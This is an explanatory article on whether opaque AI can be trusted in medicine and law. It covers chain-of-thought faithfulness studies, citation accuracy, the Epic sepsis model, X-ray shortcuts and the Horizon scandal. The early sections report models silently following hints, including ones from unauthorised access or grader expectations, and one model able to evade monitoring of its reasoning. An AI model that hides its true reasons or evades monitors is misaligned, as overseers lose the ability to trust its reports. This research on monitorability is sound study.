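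Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The five kinds of hint that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that 69.7 per cent did. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also varied with the hint:

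| Hint towards a wrong answer | Answers it changed | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

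The hints that models most often left out are the ones a doctor is most likely to give by accident, such as a specialist's opinion or the model's own recommendation from the day before.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second method, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, but this is not good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

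Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, though a short answer may omit it because it omits most of the reasoning.

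The doctor can run a version of this test herself by opening a new conversation and asking about aspirin without mentioning her colleague. It is better to do this several times, because answers can vary by chance. If the model consistently goes back to 12 weeks, the colleague's opinion probably changed its answer, regardless of the reasoning it gave.

She can also ask the model opposite questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with different arguments for each, as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. If the model agrees in one conversation that the patient should start before 16 weeks, and in another that she should start later, at least one answer is wrong. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so. A model that passes both checks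 may still be consistently wrong.

### Does a missing hint make the reasoning false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot list everything that affected an answer, so a chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe steps that mattered.

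They first reproduced the usual result with three fairly small models. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced these chains with three dots and let the model answer again. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and the highest rate was 60 per cent. A different test made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, it found a step that mattered in at least half of the chains it could assess.

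In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' chains of thought or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer despite an added mistake, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, though all the models tested are now old. Doctors usually cannot edit the chain of thought in a finished product, so they have to leave such tests to researchers.

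Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. If a chain omits the hint only for lack of space, they reasoned, some of the other attempts should mention it. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does so:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of attempts that ended in the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90 per cent with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

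The figure of 90 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because a hint that appears in only 13 per cent of a model's attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16. The doctor normally reads one attempt. If the model recommends waiting until 20 weeks because her colleague suggested it, she needs to know this, even if other steps in the reasoning also contributed. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but it can still be the omission that matters most to her.

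### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Google DeepMind's alignment team argues in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that unfaithful reasoning may still be useful if models leave things out mainly on easy tasks. A model can answer an easy question without a chain of thought, so the chain it writes need not contain the real reason. To get a hard question right, the model has to write down intermediate steps, so a reader can see at least those.

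Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 on Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families. Each model received 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright in data attached to the question. A complex hint gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The hint therefore points to option C.

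All 11 models followed simple hints more often than they would have chosen the same answer by chance, and often did so without mentioning the hint. The rate of this silent following was 38 percentage points above chance for GPT-5.5, but only three points above chance for two other models. With complex hints, silent following fell to about the chance rate for most models and to five points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

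Claude Opus 4.8 is perhaps the best evidence for the argument, because it kept using the hints and showed its reasoning. Most other models largely stopped following complex hints, so there was less hint use to conceal. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether a model failed to work out a hint or was less inclined to follow it once it had to reason explicitly.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that which tasks require a written chain of thought depends on the model. Most models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. Developers therefore cannot assume that a result for one model holds for the next. More encouragingly, models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, though Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could stop this.

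The aspirin question is mostly the easy kind, because a capable model can probably recall the recommendation without writing any steps. The argument therefore gives the doctor little assurance about the reasons she reads. But suppose she also asks when the patient will reach 12 weeks, counting from a last period that began on 3 March. If the chain of thought counts 84 days to 26 May, she can check the date on a calendar. As with Fok and Weld's path through a maze, she can do this whether or not the model found the date by counting.

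### What developers report about current models

Developers read models' chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that this can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. A chain of thought can therefore be informative even if it is not a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

The latest reports suggest that the chain of thought is becoming less informative in some of the strongest models. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and said that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. This weakens the argument from hard tasks, because Astra may not need to write down its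 steps on a task where an earlier model did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model can sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when testers push it to.

Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still considered its chain of thought legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its reasoning about being graded into words. The model's *System Card*, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, describes its reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but according to Davies and Bearman the audit scores for it have been improving in the company's more powerful models.

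These reports come from the developers' own tests, which differ too much for a fair comparison between companies. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and outsiders usually need access to the raw chains of thought to repeat the existing ones. Some of the measures have little to do with faithfulness. Davies and Bearman recommend a legibility score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text, but they stress that it does not measure whether the reasoning is correct or faithful, so a made-up justification could well score 4.

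Most of this work is about catching a model that cheats or does something harmful. It gives hospitals reason to be cautious about treating a chain of thought as a record of how the model decided, but it does not measure how often a model's stated reasons for medical advice are unfaithful.

### Why citations are easier to check

A citation points to a text that the model did not write. The doctor can open the guideline on high blood pressure and read what it recommends about aspirin. The guideline supports the recommendation equally well whether the model used it to reach its answer or found it afterwards.

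She first has to find out whether the source exists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages, 55.4 per cent of the responses were fabricated, meaning that they matched no indexed paper. The rate was 35.3 per cent for the five models first released in 2026. Even references to real papers often contained mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a real paper with a working identifier 77.6 per cent of the time, but only 54.6 per cent of its responses were correct in every detail.

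A false reference can do harm even if nobody looks it up. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-written health information for patients, warns that such references create a false sense of legitimacy. A doctor can catch an invented paper with a quick search.

Software can largely avoid invented sources by retrieving documents first and having the model answer from them. The doctor still has to check whether the sources support the model's claims, and earlier studies found that they often don't. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these studies. In SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit, half or more of models' answers to medical questions lacked full support from their sources. In VERICITE, a 2026 study, only a minority of cited claims followed from the source.

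Zhang and colleagues tested a format that should make checking faster, in which the model attaches a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They gave 14 models 222 questions that another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All 14 received the same guideline sections. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, this model's judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers, who did not know its answers.

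| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | Supported claims after a search of the guideline sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In this study, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The passage it quoted supports the dose and the purpose but does not mention when to start. A doctor who sees a genuine quotation about aspirin and preeclampsia could easily assume that it supports the whole recommendation.

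In most of the failures, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added something else. The quotation contradicted the claim in only two of the more than 7,000 claims with a genuine quotation. The last column of the table shows that the missing support was often in the guideline sections the model had received. Claude Opus 5 therefore seems to have based most of its claims on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. It wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences are harder to support in full, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions to require a quotation for every point, most models improved, though none closed the gap.

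These results probably overstate how well the models would do in practice, because every question had an answer in the guidelines, and a doctor may ask about a patient whom no guideline covers. The rates also measure support, not medical correctness. A claim may be true without full support, or fully supported but wrong because the guideline is out of date.

To check the aspirin recommendation, the doctor can compare each part of the sentence with the quotation, notice that "12 weeks" is missing from the quotation, and look for it in the guideline. This takes longer than reading the quotation but much less time than researching the question from the beginning. She still has to decide whether the recommendation suits her patient, because she may not have told the model about a reason to avoid aspirin. The quotations also don't show sources that the model left out, so if another guideline gives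 a different starting date, she will have to find it herself.

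## How does opacity lead to unjustified trust and weak validation?

A doctor can check one recommendation against a guideline, but finding out how often the software is right requires comparing its outputs with what happened to many patients. One argument against opaque systems is that opacity makes people less likely to make this comparison, so they come to trust a system simply because nobody has shown that it fails.

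### The steps of the argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. People outside the company cannot inspect the system.
2. Buyers therefore rely on the vendor's own accuracy figures.
3. Users judge the system by its reputation and by whether its outputs look plausible.
4. Users recognise few of its errors and report even fewer.
5. Managers take the lack of reports as evidence that the system is reliable, and see no need to test it.

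Many vendors keep their systems secret, and there is some evidence that buyers rely on vendors. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly deploy sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Many of the hospitals in California's inquiry also relied on vendors' own assessments. But this evidence does not show that hospitals would have tested more if the vendors had been more open.

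Experiments support the claim that users judge outputs by how plausible they seem. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians followed biased scores when the bias resembled real medical knowledge. There is weaker evidence that users rely on the system's reputation. All the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much the system's credibility influenced them.

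The same experiments show that professionals miss many errors, but the experiments did not measure how often professionals report the errors they do notice. There is also little direct evidence on whether hospital managers treat a lack of reports as proof of reliability.

If managers do reason this way, a simple calculation shows when they would be wrong. Suppose a hospital thinks a new system is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that a sound system has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a complaint in its first year. If staff easily recognise faults, a faulty system might have a 90 per cent chance of drawing one, and a year without complaints would raise the probability that the system is sound from 50 to 91 per cent. If staff rarely recognise faults, a faulty system might have only a 5 per cent chance, and a year without complaints would raise the probability to just 51 per cent. A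 manager who doesn't know how well her staff spot errors cannot tell which case applies.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The model was proprietary, but it was a fairly simple type called penalised logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the inputs included demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data.

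Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

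In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At the usual alert threshold, the model identified 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag nearly 170 patients without sepsis, so staff would receive alerts for just under one patient in five.

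Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The two sides had measured different things. A member of the research team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team considered this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, and also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins. The timing matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor has recognised the problem.

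The choice of inputs may have made this worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on her order gives her little new information. Yet the alert can still count as a success if the only criterion is that it came before the recorded onset of sepsis.

A hospital could not have discovered any of this from the figure of 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis, the point from which it measured time, and whether the inputs included the doctors' own treatment decisions. Epic could have disclosed all of this without revealing any of the model's weights.

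Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools pooled three studies with 922,754 cases, for a combined value of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results came from real differences between hospitals or methods, not chance.

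### What changed in the second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. This is much harder for a person to follow than a weighted sum. Epic also addressed earlier problems with the method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including the University of Michigan. The original model ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

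| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Penalised logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model performed better at every site, and this time the results supported Epic's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues got those figures from a video call with two people at Epic in February 2025, which suggests that outsiders still depend heavily on what a vendor chooses to tell them.

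Alerts can still be hard to use when the AUROC is good. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for them, it caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

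A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers evaluate it. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when they judged the model once per patient stay, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The second figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert now.

The hospitals in the study were already using the revised model, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made it look correct. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that have not done so. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

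By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. This looks like the uncritical trust that opacity is expected to produce, though some of these organisations could have tested the original locally and found good reason to keep it. At one of the four health systems, the original model reached 0.84, slightly above the top of Epic's range.

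### COVID-19 and shortcuts in chest X-rays

Independent researchers found the first Epic model's weakness as soon as they tested it on a hospital's patients, but some image models have faults that an ordinary test does not reveal.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes how a model can learn a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies a diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Its examples include pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a collection of X-rays will contain many images that show both, and a model can do well by detecting the drain.

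Developers usually test a model on images set aside at random from their collection. These test images contain drains about as often as the training images do, so the model appears accurate. But the patients who most need the model's help have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no drain. When the researchers excluded images with drains from two public collections, the models' performance fell. Like the antibiotic order in the sepsis model, the drain reflects what a doctor has already concluded.

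Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers collected chest X-rays of infected patients in a shared repository, and many groups used such images to build models that detected the disease. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports that DeGrave and colleagues investigated whether the models' high accuracy came from shortcuts and found that high-performing systems relied on them in many cases. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists the patient's position as a known shortcut in COVID-19 detection.

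DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods together with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Researchers can use such a network to redraw a healthy patient's X-ray so that it resembles those of infected patients, and then see what changed. If the lungs look much the same but the lettering in the corner is different, the lettering is a likely shortcut.

Ordinary test data can hide this. Suppose a developer gets all the COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, and the two hospitals print different labels on their images. A model that relies only on the label will be right about every image in the developer's test set, because those images come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital that treats both kinds of patient, it will do no better than guessing.

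External validation would expose that model, but it may not expose one that relies on the patient's position. Hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray very ill patients lying down, because they cannot stand. A model that used position could perform well at several new hospitals and still miss infected patients who were well enough to stand.

Explanation methods were useful here because researchers were searching for false clues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the methods are much less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. The chest drain test needed no explanation method, but somebody had to think of drains and identify which images contained them.

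The COVID-19 case does not fit the argument about secrecy well, because researchers could examine these models and the public images used to develop them. The models looked reliable because the test data shared the flaws of the training data, and because no one could tell from a neural network's parameters that it had learned the wrong thing.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was the accounting software that the UK Post Office used in its branches. Programmers wrote its rules, and it did not learn from data. If it showed that a branch should have had £5,000 more than was in the till, the Post Office could accuse the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of taking the money.

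The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. This increase was a strong reason to check whether the software was detecting more theft or producing false shortfalls.

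English law made it harder to find out whether a computer was faulty. According to the UK Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this section, and Parliament did so. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the change.

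Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the repeal reversed the burden of proof in practice. The Law Commission had not expected it to burden defendants too heavily. Formally, a defendant only has to show that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked.

But sub-postmasters had almost no way to show even that. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an opinion article by a member of the House of Lords, cites Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented many of them. Marshall explained that defendants had to describe Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls they had experienced. Theft would also produce a shortfall. The Post Office and its contractor Fujitsu held the evidence that could distinguish a system error from theft, such as error logs and records of known bugs, but they had no matching duty to reveal what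 might be unreliable.

The Horizon case departs from the usual argument because many sub-postmasters did recognise that something was wrong, and said so in court. The legal presumption gave the Post Office's silence about faults more weight than the sub-postmasters' complaints. It made the last step of the argument, inferring reliability from a lack of evidence of faults, a rule of law.

According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, since a prosecutor who hides a bug could also give false assurances under a stricter rule. But a stricter rule would at least have required the Post Office to provide evidence that Horizon worked, giving defendants something specific to challenge.

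The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act overturned the convictions on 24 May 2024, but the presumption is still in place. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it on 10 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a software fault could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

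At its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. It signed amended rules six weeks later, but the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* do not mention computer evidence.

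The committee's worry is reasonable, because computer records now appear in a very large share of prosecutions, including routine driving offences. The Ministry of Justice proposed to address this by limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Other countries manage with stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols.

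Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting three appeals against convictions based on software older than Horizon, two of them involving a program called Capture. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is reviewing about 30 more cases. Lord Beamish, who campaigned on the issue, said that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it. In such cases the system may be opaque to everyone, because the records that would explain it have disappeared.

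### Does opacity cause weak validation?

The sepsis model, the X-ray models and Horizon are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often opacity leads to weak validation. They also differ in ways that make a single cause unlikely.

Readable systems can be badly tested too. Fujitsu's programmers could read Horizon's code, but this did not protect the sub-postmasters. Epic's original sepsis model was simpler in type than its successor, yet it did worse in outside tests and fell further short of its developer's claims. Even if Epic had published every weight, a doctor could not have worked out from them that the model's AUROC at Michigan would be 0.63.

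Publication would still have helped, because a clinician who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs might well have asked whether the alerts would come too late. Reading a model can reveal some design faults before anyone collects data, but it cannot replace the data.

Reported figures for proprietary models are not always inflated. Epic also sells a proprietary model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools found a pooled AUROC of 0.70 for this model, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. The revised sepsis model is proprietary and complex, but it has had a larger independent test than many published scores are likely to get.

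Hospitals may also skip validation for reasons unrelated to opacity. Even if the vendor publishes everything, validation requires money, staff who can extract the data, and a definition of the outcome that doctors accept. To separate these causes from opacity, researchers would have to compare how often hospitals validate open and proprietary models that do similar jobs.

### Secrecy and complexity

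To measure a system's accuracy, a tester needs its outputs and a trustworthy record of what happened, and both can be available however complex the system is. The four health systems tested Epic's boosted trees by comparing scores with patients' records, without having to follow how the trees produced those scores.

Secrecy can remove both, depending on what the company keeps secret:

| What outsiders cannot see | Can they measure accuracy? | Example |
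|---|---|---|
| How a published but complex model reaches its outputs | Yes | Neural networks for chest X-rays |
| The formula, when they have the outputs and outcomes | Yes | Epic's sepsis models, for hospitals that use them |
| The outputs for other cases, the error logs and the known faults | Usually not | Horizon, for sub-postmasters |

A hospital that buys a secret formula can test it if its contract allows this and it stores the scores, but an academic with no link to a hospital cannot, because she has neither the scores nor the patients' records. A sub-postmaster was even worse off. She could count the cash in her till, but Horizon supplied the figure she had to compare it with, so she had no independent record of what the balance should have been.

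People can still test a complex model, but its complexity makes it harder to know which tests to run. If a model for collapsed lungs used a short list of named findings that included "chest drain", a radiologist would probably object at once. With a neural network, she would first have to suspect that the model relies on drains, then compare its results with and without them. A hospital can contractually require a vendor to provide outputs and error records, but it still has to work out which shortcut to look for.

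## Must high-stakes systems be understandable, or is thorough validation enough?

A hospital testing a complex model may not know which faults to look for, so some researchers conclude that hospitals, courts and banks should use only models that people can understand. Others think that a thoroughly tested system needs no explanation, and that requiring one could harm patients if it made the advice less accurate.

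### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should stop adding explanations to opaque models and instead build models simple enough for people to follow. One of her examples is a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules that the software tries in order. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

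1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old man with one previous offence, the list predicts no arrest. A judge can see that one more offence would change the prediction, and that the list ignores whether he has a job or a home.

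An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can skip most of them by proving that they cannot be the best, and it solved this problem in under a minute.

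Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data, although COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. People enter these facts by hand, and if they mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of three-item ones.

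A judge who understands a model can also see what it leaves out and take that into account. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. But she notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity.

Her objection to added explanations also applies to complex models. An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell in which cases it disagrees. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may describe a different computation. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the outputs of a score that never uses race. Rudin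 thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. Although the statement "without the fever, the predicted risk would be 30 per cent" leaves out almost everything about a sepsis model, it can still be exactly true. A user may read too much into it, as people do with Shapley values, but that doesn't make it unfaithful to the model.

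### The model that treated asthma as protective

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case for readable models. The aim was to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a readable model made it possible to see a strange rule learned from the data, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

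Caruana and colleagues favoured *additive models*, which have the form:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate contributions be added. Each *f* is a curve or a set of values that the model learns from the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age by itself, and the curve may bend in ways a single weight could not express. In this case, the term for asthma was negative.

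The data supported this because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. The model had learned the combined effect of asthma and the treatment.

Suppose 5 per cent of the patients with asthma die with intensive care, but 20 per cent would die without it, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that puts the risk for patients with asthma at 5 per cent is accurate for past patients. It would also be accurate at any other hospital that treats them the same way, so it could pass external validation. If a hospital then used the prediction to keep these patients out of intensive care, 15 more in every 100 would die.

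A doctor who saw the asthma term would object at once, and the developers could correct it by hand. It is much harder to find and correct such a fault among the parameters of a neural network. But a reader finds only the faults that conflict with what she already knows. If the treatment had instead hidden the danger of an obscure blood result, the term for that result might have looked reasonable.

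Someone who prefers validation could answer that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care, while the hospital wanted to know who could safely do without that care. They would say the hospital should test a model for the exact decision it will support. That is good advice, but somebody first has to notice that the two questions differ, and here the asthma term revealed the difference.

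### The case for validation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against requiring AI to be explainable. According to the summary in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), London argues that medicine often lacks a theory of why treatments work and that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. For example, doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without being sure how it works. London also argues that if doctors choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

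A convincing explanation can also mislead a whole profession. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

However, the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who did not, and counts how many recovered or died. Most tests of prediction models only compare scores with patients' records. The studies of Epic's sepsis models did this, and did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. London's argument therefore gives much more support to an opaque system that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial than to one that only has a good AUROC.

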